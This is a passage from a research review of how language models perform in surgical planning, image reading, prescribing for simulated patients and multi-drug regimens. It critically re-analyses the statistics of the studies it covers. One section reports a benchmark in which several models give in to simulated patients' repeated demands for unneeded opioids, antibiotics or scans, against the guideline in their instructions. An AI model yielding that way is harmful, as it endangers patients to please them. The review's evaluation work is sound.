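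Long reports can also contain useful details that a doctor may not think to include in a summary. GPT-4 identified a widened section of the aorta in one patient's CT report and correctly chose surgery. It also usually gave the same recommendation in all ten runs, whereas GPT-3.5 switched between the two operations for the same 72-year-old woman.

Even in its best result, GPT-4 only matched a simple program that the team wrote to follow the guideline's flowchart. A rule based on age alone might do almost as well. The surgical patients averaged 71 years and the catheter patients 81. If the ages in each group roughly followed a bell curve, giving a catheter valve to everyone aged 75 or over would reach a kappa of about 0.58. Preparing the patient summary is most of the work, and a language model adds little once a physician has done it.

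### How to perform it

GPT-4 answered most direct questions about surgical technique well. In March 2023, Tang, Zhong and colleagues put 40 questions to it about operations for prostate, bladder and kidney cancer (*Is Chat-GPT4 a qualified surgical oncologist?*). Three urologists scored the answers from 0 to 3, and 29 of them (72.5%) had a median score of 3. GPT-4 got full marks for how deeply to cut when removing an early bladder tumour and for how long a surgeon can safely interrupt the kidney's blood supply. It scored lower on whether to spare the nerves beside the prostate when the cancer has grown through the capsule, which depends on the patient. Two of the three urologists found many of its answers too general.

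GPT-4's plans for individual patients were much less complete. Meyer, Kfuri‐Rubens and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the potential of AI‐powered applications for clinical decision‐making in gynecologic oncology*, gave GPT-4 60 cases from a Munich hospital's tumour boards, half gynaecological and half breast, with the abbreviations and spelling mistakes left in the notes. They split each board decision into items, such as removing the womb or testing for an inherited mutation, and gave GPT-4 one point for each full match and half a point for each partial match. It earned an average of 68% of the points in breast cases and 41% in gynaecological ones.

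Some of the differences over surgery were about how extensive the operation should be. For example, GPT-4 might suggest clearing the lymph nodes from the armpit when the board wanted a sentinel node biopsy, which removes only the first node or nodes that the tumour drains to. Such an answer still earned half a point, although the larger operation carries a much higher risk of lasting swelling in the arm. The score also measured only recall, so GPT-4 lost no points for its tendency to recommend too much genetic testing.

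According to the paper's abstract, repeated prompting raised agreement to "up to 84%" in breast cases. That figure covers 12 of the 30 cases, which had started at 47%, well below the average. The other 18 must have averaged about 82% without repeated prompting, so it brought the weak cases up to the level of the rest. In 18 gynaecological cases, agreement rose from 24% to 64%.

The questions themselves gave GPT-4 much of the answer. One example was "Should lymph nodes also be examined?", although Meyer and colleagues (a different team from the one that tested GPT-4o on rectal cancer) call the questions open-ended. A doctor who asks that has already noticed what is missing. The 84% is therefore a fair estimate of what GPT-4 could produce with an expert's prompting, but weak evidence of whether it would help a doctor who had also overlooked the lymph nodes.

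GPT-5.5 did better on breast surgery, and the results separate the parts of the operation. The overall agreement of 90.8% in *Large Language Models as Decision Support in Breast Cancer Management* included four surgical decisions for each of the 86 patients:

| Surgical decision | Agreement with the board | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Which lymph nodes to remove from the armpit | 93.0% | 0.86 |
| Whether to remove the whole breast or part of it | 87.2% | 0.74 |
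| Whether to reshape the breast during the operation | 82.6% | 0.65 |
| Whether to reconstruct the breast | 80.2% | 0.60 |

GPT-4 scored highest on decisions about the lymph nodes, above the earlier choice between removing all or part of the breast, probably because guidelines have detailed rules about lymph nodes. Guidelines help much less with reshaping and reconstruction, which depend on the woman's anatomy and wishes and on what the surgeon can do. Performance seems to depend on how far written rules settle the decision, and it is usually worse on later decisions because fewer rules cover them.

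GPT-5.5 agreed with the reference on radiotherapy and hormone treatment in all 86 patients, but this exaggerates the gap between surgery and other treatment because surgery had a different kind of reference. The reference for surgery was the operation the patient had actually had, while the team derived the reference for drugs and radiotherapy from guidelines and had the coordinating surgeon confirm it. On surgery, GPT-5.5 therefore had to predict a particular surgeon's choice rather than a guideline's recommendation. The vignettes also omitted patients' preferences, so GPT-5.5 could not know whether a woman wanted a reconstruction.

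A larger study avoids this problem by using the board's decisions throughout. *Discrepancies Between MDT Recommendations and AI-Generated Decisions in Gynecologic Oncology* (Pergialiotis, Thomakos and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5 with a hospital board in Athens on 599 patients. Agreement on surgery (kappa 0.64) was lower than on chemotherapy (0.73) and radiotherapy (0.79), but higher than on targeted and hormonal drugs (0.56). Disagreements over treatment were more likely in patients whose cancer had returned. Many of them had already had surgery, which changes the anatomy in ways that are hard to convey in a summary. However, the paper dates the tests to March 2025, five months before OpenAI released GPT-5, so either the date or the name of the model must be wrong.

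### Reconstruction, hand surgery and sports injuries

Plastic surgeons repairing a lower-leg wound must choose among many techniques, from a simple skin graft to moving a block of tissue with its own blood supply. In *Pilot Study on AI Image Analysis for Lower-Limb Reconstruction*, Graul, Pais and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 photographs of four wounds, each with a short invented case history and four possible repairs. They asked 52 plastic surgeons and residents the same questions.

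| Case | Specialists' most common answer | Specialists who agreed with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | C (95%) | 95% |
| 2 | C (61%) | 0% |
| 3 | A (66%) | 11% |
| 4 | D (97%) | 0% |

GPT-4 agreed with the majority of specialists in one of four cases, the average result of guessing. Four cases are far too few to measure its ability, but it chose repairs that no specialist wanted in cases 2 and 4, which is still worrying. It gave the same answers when the researchers asked again, so repeating the question would not have exposed the problem. Some of the patients had diabetes or blocked arteries, and Graul and colleagues think GPT-4 failed to consider these conditions. A technique that suits the wound may fail if the leg's blood supply is poor.

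The survey is an imperfect reference. Only 9% of those invited completed it, and the team deliberately left some of the most obvious repairs off the list. In case 3, a third of the specialists disagreed with the majority.

*How Well Does ChatGPT-4o Reason?* (Dietrich, De Pellegrin and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o on three hand surgery cases in which surgeons disagree about the best operation. Thirty-four hand surgeons and 18 residents rated its answers from 1 to 5. The clinical relevance of its advice averaged 3.9 for carpal tunnel syndrome, 3.8 for arthritis at the base of the thumb and 2.7 for a wrist bone that had failed to heal. The abstract names the thumb case as the weakest, but the wrist case received the lowest of these ratings. Reviewers said that the answers were well organised but often lacked detail about the surgery.

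The raters agreed very little with one another, with agreement between 0.11 and 0.25 on a scale where 1 is perfect. This follows from the choice of cases, because a surgeon who prefers one operation for thumb arthritis will mark down an answer that recommends another. The average ratings therefore reflect how acceptable Swiss hand surgeons found GPT-4o's advice more than whether it was right.

The most favourable of these studies has the weakest design. In *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence models GPT-4 and GPT-3.5*, Saglam, Uludag and colleagues (2025) had 56 professionals rate both models' plans for ten sports injuries without knowing which model had written which plan. The raters preferred GPT-4 on every criterion, including the detail of its surgical technique, and the overall difference was large.

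Half of the raters were physiotherapists, who don't perform operations, and the team had no guideline or agreed answer to check the plans against. A separate panel had also validated the plans before the raters saw them, which may have removed the worst mistakes. The study is evidence that GPT-4's descriptions of surgery were more convincing than GPT-3.5's, but not that a surgeon could safely follow them.

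The published treatment summary lists an operation for all ten patients, including one with plantar fasciitis (a common cause of heel pain) and a runner with a stress fracture of the shin. Doctors normally try nonsurgical treatment first for both conditions, and neither case summary mentions that it had failed. Raters who focus on how well a plan describes an operation may not consider whether the patient needs one.

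### Reading the scans

Most of these studies gave GPT-4 written descriptions of scans rather than the images. This loses little information for the decision to operate, because a guideline may require only a finding such as "complete tear of the tendon". But to plan the operation, a surgeon needs distances, angles and the position of nearby nerves and vessels, and radiology reports leave out much of this.

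The models of 2025 could not read medical images well enough to plan surgery from them. *Reliability of Large Language Model-Based Artificial Intelligence in AIS Assessment* (Aktan, Koşar and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on X-rays of 125 adolescents who had surgery for scoliosis, a sideways curve of the spine. The surgeon has to choose the highest and lowest vertebrae to fuse. Fusing too few vertebrae can let the curve return, and fusing too many limits the patient's movement. Two surgeons, working independently, chose the same pair of vertebrae in 88.8% of cases. GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 matched the surgeons' agreed choice in between 0.8% and 12.0% of cases.

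Exact matching is a harsh rule, since a plan that was off by one vertebra scored the same as a plan for the wrong part of the spine. But near misses can't fully explain the low scores. When the team repeated the test a week later, the models' answers matched their earlier ones no more than chance would predict. The models also often misidentified the vertebrae at the ends of the curve, and identifying these is the first step in measuring it. DeepSeek-R1's result is probably best ignored, because DeepSeek released R1 as a text model.

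GPT-4o had trouble with much simpler images too. In *Artificial intelligence meets pediatric orthopedics*, it detected a fracture in only 57 of 291 X-rays of children's elbows in which the bone was completely displaced. Gemini 2.0 detected 200 and Claude 3.5 detected 169. This casts some doubt on how much the images contributed to GPT-4's perfect score on fractures in the study by Dagher and colleagues. GPT-4 also had a written vignette, which may have been enough.

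Newer models are better at recognising what is in an image. *Performance of multimodal large language models on image‐based surgical anatomy, anatomical pathology* (Lu, Cheng and Gopalan, 2026) tested four models on 208 medical school exam questions, presented as images without accompanying text. About a fifth concerned surgical anatomy. ChatGPT-5.1 scored highest, at 75.5%. Planning an operation requires much more than naming a structure in a teaching image, though, and models still seem to measure poorly. A 2026 review, *Large Language Models in Spine Surgery*, describes a test on 122 scoliosis X-rays in which four general-purpose models measured the curve with larger errors than doctors accept. None correctly identified the S-shaped curves.

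In a test described in the same review, GPT-4o answered simulated emergency spine consultations, and raters scored its written advice above that of qualified spine surgeons. This task has little in common with the X-ray tasks, where the results were strikingly different. An emergency consultation mostly requires recognising a dangerous pattern and recommending the standard response, which the literature describes at length.

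Many researchers still avoid the problem by describing the images in words. *Comparative performance of Gemini and DeepSeek large language models* (Işık, Baklacı and colleagues, October 2026) tested Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek 3.2 on planning 121 operations on the mastoid, the bone behind the ear. The models received case descriptions containing the findings from the ear examination, hearing tests and scans. This is a reasonable way to compare their surgical knowledge, but it leaves out the surgeon's own reading of the scan. GPT-6 and the other leading models of late 2026 may well read scans better than the models in these studies, and repeating the scoliosis test on them would be a quick way to find out.

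### Local skill and the limits of agreement

The right operation also depends on who will perform it, which better image reading would not reveal. Of the specialists who answered the survey on leg wounds, 82% did microsurgery, in which the surgeon joins tiny blood vessels under a microscope. A hospital without such a surgeon would have to choose a simpler repair or send the patient elsewhere. None of the vignettes described here included what the local team could do, although a sentence or two would have been enough.

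Surgeons' choices are also least reliable as a reference standard when it comes to technique. *From Algorithms to Clinics*, an August 2026 review of AI for scoliosis, discusses ScoliosisPLAN, a specialised program that predicts which vertebrae surgeons would fuse. Its developers left 42 patients with long-term complications out of the main analysis. When they ran the program on those patients, it agreed with the original surgical plan in 28 cases. The plan may not have caused the complications in every case, but a score based on agreement with the surgeon would have counted all 28 as successes.

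## Unneeded and harmful drugs in simulated patients

Whether a patient needs a drug depends on the disease. Aspirin is a standard treatment for unstable angina (chest pain from a narrowed heart artery that may soon block), but it can trigger an attack in some people with asthma. So to count unneeded drugs, researchers must know what the patient really has. Medical records are a poor guide because they contain only the doctor's diagnosis. If a doctor mistakes a heart attack for pneumonia and prescribes antibiotics, the antibiotics will look appropriate in the record.

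### How simulated patients work

Simulated patients, also called standardised patients, are local people whom researchers train to present the same illness to many doctors without revealing that they are acting (Kwan, Daniels and colleagues, 2019, *Use of standardised patients for healthcare quality research*). Because the researchers chose the illness, they know which drugs it requires and can count any others as overtreatment. Someone observing real consultations can see what the doctor prescribes but has to guess what was wrong with the patient.

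In Nairobi, a simulated patient with symptoms of a heart attack was misdiagnosed and left with antibiotics but no aspirin. A single consultation can include both an error of commission and an error of omission, so a study that counts only one kind will miss part of the problem.

The method covers only a single visit and doesn't work for conditions with visible signs, such as injuries or pregnancy. Trained patients also describe their symptoms more clearly than many real patients do. The lack of physical signs matters less when testing a chatbot, which can't examine anyone.

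### The 2023 experiment with GPT-3.5

In August 2023, Si, Yang and colleagues (2024) used simulated patients to test ChatGPT (*Quality and Accountability of ChatGPT in Health Care*). The model was GPT-3.5, not GPT-4, although the abstract calls it only "ChatGPT". The researchers asked it to act as a doctor in a low- or middle-income country. Trained patients then presented nine common infectious and non-infectious diseases, three times each. The patients gave standard replies to its questions and recorded every diagnosis and drug it suggested, which the researchers compared with clinical guidelines.

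| Result | Trials (of 27) |
|---|---|
| First diagnosis correct | 18 (67%) |
| At least one correct diagnosis | 20 (74%) |
| First drug appropriate | 16 (59%) |
| At least one appropriate drug | 22 (81%) |
| At least one unneeded or harmful drug | 23 (85%) |

The last two rows add up to 45, so at least 18 of the 27 trials must have included both an appropriate drug and an unneeded or harmful one. Misdiagnosis wasn't the main cause, since 16 of the 23 trials with an unneeded or harmful drug also had a correct diagnosis.

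The 85% is a rough figure. Treating the 27 trials as independent gives a 95% interval from 68% to 94%, and the real uncertainty is larger because the trials covered only nine diseases. Still, the problem affected most of those diseases. Only four trials were free of unneeded or harmful drugs, so for at least five diseases GPT-3.5 suggested one all three times.

The 85% figure for GPT-3.5 combines unnecessary and harmful drugs, so it doesn't mean that the model would have harmed 85% of patients. A needless vitamin would count the same as a dangerous heart drug. A chart in the paper marks the two categories in different colours, but the text reports only the combined figure.

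Si and colleagues compare the 85% with a range of 28% to 64% for primary care doctors in earlier studies. Their later paper describes that range as the share of visits with "low-value care", which may include needless tests as well as drugs. *The effect of overuse by primary healthcare institutions on medical expenses* found overtreatment in 57% of 242 simulated-patient visits in western China. Drugs accounted for about 63% of those cases, or roughly 36% of all visits. GPT-3.5 probably overprescribed more than these doctors, but the diseases and settings differed too much to estimate the gap.

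### ERNIE Bot and 384 consultations

The follow-up, *Quality safety and disparity of an AI chatbot in managing chronic diseases* (Si, Meng and colleagues, 2025), used far more trials but only two diseases. It reported 384 consultations with ERNIE Bot 3.5, a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu. The simulated patients had either unstable angina or asthma. The team varied six traits, including age, sex and wealth, in every possible combination. This gave 64 versions of each patient, and each consulted the chatbot three times between December 2023 and April 2024.

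ERNIE Bot included the right diagnosis in 77.3% of consultations and at least one drug that the guideline recommends in 94.3%. It also requested at least one unneeded test in 91.9% and suggested at least one inappropriate drug in 57.8% (52.6% for angina and 63.0% for asthma). It suggested an average of about four drugs per patient, and as many as 14.

The paper again counts unneeded and harmful drugs together as "inappropriate", with no separate figures, so the 57.8% measures overprescribing rather than danger. *Quality, Safety, and Disparities of AI Chatbots in Managing Chronic Diseases* (2025), a longer version of the paper, lists aspirin, the antibiotic erythromycin and the herbal remedy ginkgo liquid among the inappropriate drugs for asthma. The ginkgo would mostly waste the patient's money, while aspirin could cause a serious attack in a patient who is sensitive to it.

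### A right drug and a wrong one in the same answer

ERNIE Bot gave a correct drug more often than a correct diagnosis. One example consultation shows how this can happen. A man with asthma describes his breathlessness, and ERNIE Bot wrongly diagnoses chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lasting lung disease usually caused by smoking or polluted air. It then suggests salbutamol, which opens the airways and helps in both diseases. Under the scoring rules, salbutamol would count as a correct drug despite the wrong diagnosis.

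In the same answer, ERNIE Bot recommends two kinds of "anti-inflammatory drugs", inhaled steroids and painkillers such as ibuprofen. Inhaled steroids are a mainstay of asthma treatment. The painkillers belong to the same family as aspirin and carry the same risk for some asthma patients. ERNIE Bot probably listed the two together because doctors call both anti-inflammatory, but only the steroids treat the inflammation in asthma.

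The simulated patient was partly to blame for the wrong diagnosis. The asthma script gives him two years of symptoms and a long history of allergic rhinitis (hay fever or a similar allergy), an important clue to asthma. In the transcript, he says that the symptoms began a year ago, denies any allergies and mentions a brother with the same condition. The one-year history and the brother come from the angina script. One consultation out of 384 doesn't show how often the actors mixed up their scripts, but similar mix-ups may have caused some of ERNIE Bot's other diagnostic errors.

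Most of the unneeded drugs seem to come after the first drug in the answer. ERNIE Bot's first drug was correct in 86.2% of consultations. GPT-4o, tested on the same two diseases, listed a correct drug first in all 40 consultations, but 27 of its answers also included an inappropriate one. Patients who took only the first drug would have avoided the unneeded ones, but some would have gone without other drugs they needed.

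The patients' questions also invited long lists of drugs. In both published transcripts, the patient ends by asking for drug recommendations, and ERNIE Bot names several classes of drug, with two examples of most. A doctor would normally choose one drug from each class, so if the team counted every drug named, some of the "prescriptions" it reported were alternatives to each other.

### Comparison with physicians

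In February 2025, the team had simulated patients visit primary care doctors in Luohe, a city in central China, and consult GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. The last row of the table comes from Si and colleagues' supplement.

| | Physicians | ERNIE Bot 3.5 | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultations | 40 | 384 | 40 | 40 |
| Correct diagnosis | 25.0% | 77.3% | 92.5% | 100% |
| At least one correct drug | 10.0% | 94.3% | 100% | 100% |
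| At least one unneeded test | 35.0% | 91.9% | 92.5% | 100% |
| At least one inappropriate drug | 20.0% | 57.8% | 67.5% | 60.0% |
| Drugs per consultation | 0.65 | 4.09 | 5.50 | 5.93 |
| Average share of drugs that were inappropriate | 18.3% | 25.2% | 18.2% | 15.5% |

The chatbots gave inappropriate drugs to about three times as many patients as the doctors did. With 40 consultations each, that difference is too large to be chance, but the difference between GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 could be.

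GPT-4o's high rate of lists with at least one inappropriate drug is almost entirely due to their length. If each drug had an 18.2% chance of being inappropriate, independently of the others, a list of 5.5 drugs would contain at least one inappropriate drug 67% of the time (1 − 0.818^5.5), almost exactly the rate the team observed. A model could therefore prescribe mostly appropriate drugs and still give most patients at least one inappropriate drug.

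Si and colleagues describe the doctors' and chatbots' shares of inappropriate drugs as "very comparable", but this understates the doctors' share. The 18.3% reported for doctors appears to count visits without a prescription as zero. The doctors prescribed about 26 drugs in 40 visits, and eight of the visits included an inappropriate one, so at least 31% of their drugs were inappropriate. The doctors exposed fewer patients to unneeded drugs than the chatbots did because they prescribed so little, but a larger share of the drugs they prescribed was inappropriate.

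The doctors also rarely prescribed what the patient needed. The low figure of 10% may partly reflect sound practice, since a primary care doctor who sees unstable angina should send the patient to hospital, and a referral without a prescription apparently earns no credit in the drug score. This explanation doesn't apply to asthma, which the doctors did not diagnose in any visit.

Superficial questioning doesn't seem to explain the overprescribing, although a chatbot that can't tell two diseases apart may list drugs for both. GPT-4o covered 53% of the questions and tests that the guidelines treat as essential and DeepSeek-R1 covered 65%, yet both suggested more drugs than ERNIE Bot, which covered only 20%. Si and colleagues suggest instead that chatbots overprescribe because they face no real-world accountability and because their training data may favor exhaustive workups. The second idea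 explains more, because a model can learn to write thorough answers from its training, whereas the lack of a penalty doesn't by itself make it suggest extra drugs.

### Differences by age and income

ERNIE Bot suggested an average of 4.45 drugs to patients who said they were well off and 3.73 to those who said they were poor. The team assigned wealth independently of illness, so the extra drugs had no medical basis. ERNIE Bot may have suggested fewer drugs to some of the poorer patients to save them money, as some mentioned their limited means in the same message in which they asked for drug advice.

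The other differences are less certain. ERNIE Bot diagnosed 65-year-olds correctly more often than 55-year-olds (82.3% against 72.4%), perhaps because angina, and possibly the other diagnosis, seems more likely at 65. Older patients and richer patients were each eight or nine percentage points more likely to get an inappropriate drug, but both 95% intervals include zero. The team made 48 comparisons (six traits by eight outcomes), of which two or three would look significant by chance alone. The difference in the number of drugs by wealth would remain significant after correcting for this, but the difference in diagnosis by age would not.

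Richer patients also got slightly more tests (3.26 against 2.93). Favouritism doesn't easily explain this, because the patients revealed their wealth only shortly before the prescription. In both published transcripts, ERNIE Bot had already recommended tests by then.

### Real visits to an emergency department

Williams, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the use of large language models to provide clinical recommendations*, used real patients instead. They gave GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo only the history and physical examination from notes of adult emergency visits at the University of California, San Francisco. The models had to answer yes or no on whether to admit the patient, whether to order a scan or X-ray, and whether to give antibiotics. The reference standard was what had happened at the visit. A resident physician with two years of postgraduate training answered the same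 questions from the same notes.

For each question, the team used 1,000 visits that reflected the department's usual mix of patients. The table shows how many of these patients each would have treated. For the models, it gives results from the simplest of four prompts.

| Patients out of 1,000 | What happened | Physician | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4-turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admit to hospital | 238 | 230 | 951 | 805 |
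| Scan or X-ray | 630 | 636 | 933 | 750 |
| Antibiotics | 172 | 238 | 804 | 223 |

GPT-3.5-turbo recommended nearly every intervention for nearly every patient. GPT-4-turbo over-recommended admission almost as much but recommended antibiotics far less often. Its accuracy on antibiotics was 82% to 83%, depending on the prompt, compared with 78% for the physician.

Accuracy is a weak measure here, because answering "no" for every patient would also have scored 83%. With the simplest prompt, GPT-4-turbo wrongly recommended antibiotics for 117 patients and missed 66 who had received them. The physician did somewhat worse on both, with 142 and 76. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, works out at 0.43 for GPT-4-turbo and 0.34 for the physician, so neither agreed closely with the treating doctors.

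Averaged over the three questions, GPT-4-turbo's accuracy was 8% lower than the physician's and GPT-3.5-turbo's was 24% lower. HCPLive's *Physicians Should Not Use ChatGPT for Clinical Recommendations, Study Indicates* (2024) mistakenly gives 8% and 24% as the models' accuracy. In the same article, Williams suggests that the models tend to recommend intervention because health websites tell readers to see a doctor. This explanation fits the admissions well but the antibiotics less well, since health websites also often warn against unnecessary antibiotics, and GPT-4-turbo may have learned from those warnings.

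These results are compatible with the simulated-patient studies because the questions and reference standards differ. A model asked for drug advice can recommend several drugs, which it can't do when answering a yes/no question about one treatment. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the patients' actual care may not have been the best, so the emergency figures measure agreement with one hospital's doctors. Only the simulated-patient studies show directly whether a patient needed the drug.

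### Newer models and patients who insist

More recent tests have simulated patients who demand a drug. *SycoEval-EM* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had 19 models play an emergency doctor in October 2025. The patient, played by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, wanted antibiotics for viral sinusitis, opioids for a strained back or a CT scan for a migraine, which guidelines advise against in those cases. The patient kept asking over ten rounds. Each model had the relevant guideline in its instructions, so it didn't have to recall the rule.

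Mistral Medium 3.1 agreed to the request in every conversation, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 3 Mini never did. Among OpenAI's models, GPT-3.5 Turbo agreed in 64% of its 75 conversations, GPT-4o mini in 47% and GPT-5 in 17%. GPT-5 refused every request for antibiotics or opioids but agreed to the scan in 13 of 25 conversations. Newer models didn't always refuse more often. GPT-5 mini agreed in 47% of conversations, the same rate as GPT-4o mini, and in more than half of those about opioids.

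This is one of the few tests that distinguish a dangerous drug from a merely unneeded one. Across all the models, the patient obtained opioids in 27% of conversations, antibiotics in 38% and the scan in 44%. Peng and colleagues think opioids were obtained least often because writing about them emphasises addiction and overdose, while the harm from a needless scan is less obvious. That is plausible, but there was only one case of each kind, so the differences could also come from the details of the cases. For example, the sinusitis patient had been ill for eight days, and the guideline allows antibiotics from the tenth.

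These rates don't show how often a model would offer an unneeded drug without being pushed. Other recent tests provide little evidence on this. *RxSafeBench* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested drug choice in simulated consultations, but its multiple-choice format requires a model to pick the most appropriate option, so the model can't add a second drug. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) found that several models recommended self-care much less often than clinicians did, which suggests that models newer than GPT-4 still tend to recommend too much care.

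Simulated patients may also represent real ones poorly. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, simulated users did better than real people who consulted the same chatbots, and their scores only weakly predicted which scenarios real people would find hard. Real patients would probably push for a drug less persistently than Gemini did, but they might leave out the symptom that shows they don't need it.

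## Drug regimens for patients with several conditions

Each simulated patient had only one disease to treat, yet GPT-3.5 suggested an unneeded or harmful drug in 85% of trials. Many real patients, especially older ones, have several diseases and take at least one drug for each. Guideline panels mostly write about one disease at a time, so a doctor who follows every relevant guideline can end up with a regimen (the full list of a patient's drugs with doses, routes and timing) that none of the panels would recommend.

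A hypothetical 78-year-old woman has atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat), osteoarthritis and failing kidneys. She needs an anticoagulant for her atrial fibrillation, but some anticoagulants leave the body mainly through the kidneys and could build up in her blood and cause bleeding. Osteoarthritis guidelines recommend anti-inflammatory painkillers such as ibuprofen, but ibuprofen is contraindicated for her (unsafe because of another condition, drug or test result). It could damage her kidneys further, and it interacts with the anticoagulant to make bleeding more likely. If she already takes ibuprofen, stopping it is the most useful thing her doctor can do.

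Doses depend on other diseases too. The liver breaks down many sedatives, so a normal dose can be too much for someone with cirrhosis. *Large language models management of medications* (Henry, Xu and colleagues) gives the example of the antibiotic cefepime, which can harm the nervous system at high doses. Doctors reduce the dose when a patient's kidneys fail, but have to raise it again if the patient starts continuous dialysis. A model that has learned only to lower the dose in kidney failure would then undertreat the infection.

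The number of possible interactions also grows much faster than the number of drugs. A list of n drugs contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 5 drugs make 10 pairs and 15 drugs make 105.

### Seven patients in intensive care

*Large language models management of complex medication regimens* (Chase, Most and colleagues, 2025) tested four models in autumn 2023 by having them write complete regimens for intensive care patients with problems such as sepsis, pneumonia and diabetes. Critical care clinicians had written eight cases, each with the patient's history, test results, home drugs and current drugs. The models received one case with its correct regimen as an example, then wrote regimens for the other seven.

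Seven critical care pharmacists reviewed every regimen without knowing which model had produced it. They decided whether to continue or stop each drug, based on a list of appropriate drugs that the panel had agreed on by majority vote. They also judged whether the regimen contained anything life-threatening.

| | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 70B | Claude 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs per regimen | 15.1 | 12.7 | 15.9 | 11.1 |
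| Median errors per regimen | 4.1 | 4.6 | 6.9 | 4.9 |
| Errors as a share of drugs reviewed | 30% | 36% | 42% | 45% |
| Life-threatening ratings (of 49) | 8 (16.3%) | 19 (38.8%) | 14 (28.6%) | 28 (57.1%) |
| Regimens with at least one such rating (of 7) | 3 | 7 | 6 | 7 |

The third row, calculated from the paper's totals, is a fairer comparison than the second because a regimen with more drugs has more chances for error. Claude 2 made fewer errors per regimen than Llama 2, but only because it prescribed fewer drugs.

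GPT-4 made 4.1 errors per regimen, most of them mild. Across all seven cases, the typical pharmacist stopped 19 of the drugs GPT-4 chose because a better option existed, seven because the patient did not need them, and only one as an overt error. A better option might be a once-daily blood pressure drug instead of a twice-daily one.

The figures for life-threatening regimens are percentages of ratings, although the paper's abstract describes them as percentages of regimens. GPT-4 wrote only seven regimens, and three of them were each rated life-threatening by at least one pharmacist. Eight of the 21 ratings for those three were "life-threatening", so the pharmacists often disagreed about whether a regimen could be fatal. GPT-4 was clearly safer than GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 on this measure, but its advantage over Llama 2 could be due to chance.

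One of GPT-4's errors was in prescribing steroids for septic shock, in which an infection makes blood pressure collapse. It added a steroid for a patient receiving one drug to raise blood pressure but not for another who needed two, even though the second patient had the stronger case for it. An unnamed model made a more extreme error for a patient with raised pressure in the skull, recommending 250 mL of very concentrated (23.4%) saline when the usual dose is about 30 mL.

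The models also tended to copy drugs from the patient's current list without checking whether they were still needed. For example, they continued baclofen, a muscle relaxant, in a patient with no recorded spasticity. They often failed to adjust doses for kidney function, and sometimes prescribed an oral opioid by vein. A pharmacist would normally catch these errors before the drugs reached the patient, but reviewing a 15-drug regimen takes time.

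The pharmacists' median agreement with GPT-4's regimens was 3 out of 5 in the paper's results table but 2 in its discussion. The study tested only seven cases, once each, which is too few to estimate how often GPT-4 would endanger a patient. Still, its results make it hard to argue that GPT-4's regimens were safe to use unchecked.

### Heart disease with a second condition

*ChatGPT Performance Deteriorated in Patients with Comorbidities When Providing Cardiological Therapeutic Consultations* (Hao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used simpler cases but collected many more answers. The researchers paired five heart and circulation problems, such as high blood pressure and atrial fibrillation, with five other conditions: diabetes, chronic kidney disease, end-stage kidney disease, asthma and COPD. For each of the 25 pairs, they asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 ten times for the top ten drugs to treat the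 heart problem. Five cardiologists classified every drug by majority vote.

| Cardiologists' classification | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| High priority (first choice, low risk) | 2,521 (86.9%) | 2,301 (85.1%) |
| Perhaps useful | 225 | 218 |
| Not useful | 102 | 156 |
| Contraindicated | 53 | 30 |
| Total suggestions | 2,901 | 2,705 |

The paper calls the first row the approval rate and reports that GPT-4's small lead was statistically significant (p = 0.048). That test treated all 5,606 suggestions as independent, although they came from repeating the same 25 questions. A more trustworthy test, which compared the two models scenario by scenario, found no significant difference in the share of high-priority drugs (p = 0.41).

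GPT-4 suggested contraindicated drugs more often than GPT-3.5, and in more scenarios. Both models did so for atrial fibrillation with end-stage kidney disease, where one suggestion was dabigatran, an anticoagulant that the kidneys clear. GPT-4 also suggested contraindicated drugs for heart failure with end-stage kidney disease, and carvedilol for patients with asthma who had survived a heart attack. Beta-blockers like carvedilol are a standard treatment after a heart attack, but carvedilol also acts on the airways and can trigger an asthma attack.

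The gap between 53 and 30 is less reliable than it looks, again because each scenario was run ten times. If GPT-4 named the same contraindicated drug in all ten runs of a scenario, that counted ten times, so as few as six combinations of drug and scenario could account for all 53. If instead each of the 53 came from a different answer, about a fifth of GPT-4's 250 answers contained a contraindicated drug, and the 87% approval rate is compatible with either case.

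Asking for ten drugs probably made GPT-4's answers worse. No doctor would prescribe ten drugs for high blood pressure, and once a model has listed the good options, it has to add poorer ones to reach ten. The prompt also gave no test results, so GPT-4 had no information about how badly the kidneys were working in a patient with "chronic kidney disease".

Despite its title, the paper has no direct evidence that performance deteriorated, because every scenario included a second condition. Hao and colleagues compare their approval rates with 98.9% in an earlier study, apparently of skin diseases. A comparison with the same five heart problems without the second condition would have been better and simple to run.

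### The Jaccard index

To measure how similar the two models' advice was, the team used the Jaccard index. This is the number of drugs that appear on both lists, divided by the number of different drugs on the two lists together:

J = drugs on both lists / drugs on either list

Suppose one model suggests lisinopril, amlodipine, losartan, chlorthalidone and metoprolol for high blood pressure, and another suggests ramipril, amlodipine, losartan, indapamide and metoprolol. Three of the seven different drugs appear on both lists, so J is 3/7, or 0.43. J ranges from 0 for lists with no drugs in common to 1 for identical lists.

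The index averaged 0.42 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which would mean about six shared drugs if each had listed ten. Hao and colleagues describe this as low consistency, but the index can exaggerate disagreement because it compares drug names. In the invented example, lisinopril and ramipril belong to the same class and work in the same way, and the same is true of chlorthalidone and indapamide for most purposes. A doctor would regard the two lists as nearly the same advice. The index also doesn't account for safety, so two lists would score higher for sharing a dangerous choice, such as dabigatran for a patient on dialysis.

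GPT-4's answers varied more for some conditions than others. For high cholesterol, it named the same ten drugs in all ten runs, whatever the second condition was. For high blood pressure with chronic kidney disease, it named 25 different drugs in total, compared with 12 for GPT-3.5, and any single run included fewer than half of the 25.

### GPT-4o on the basic tasks

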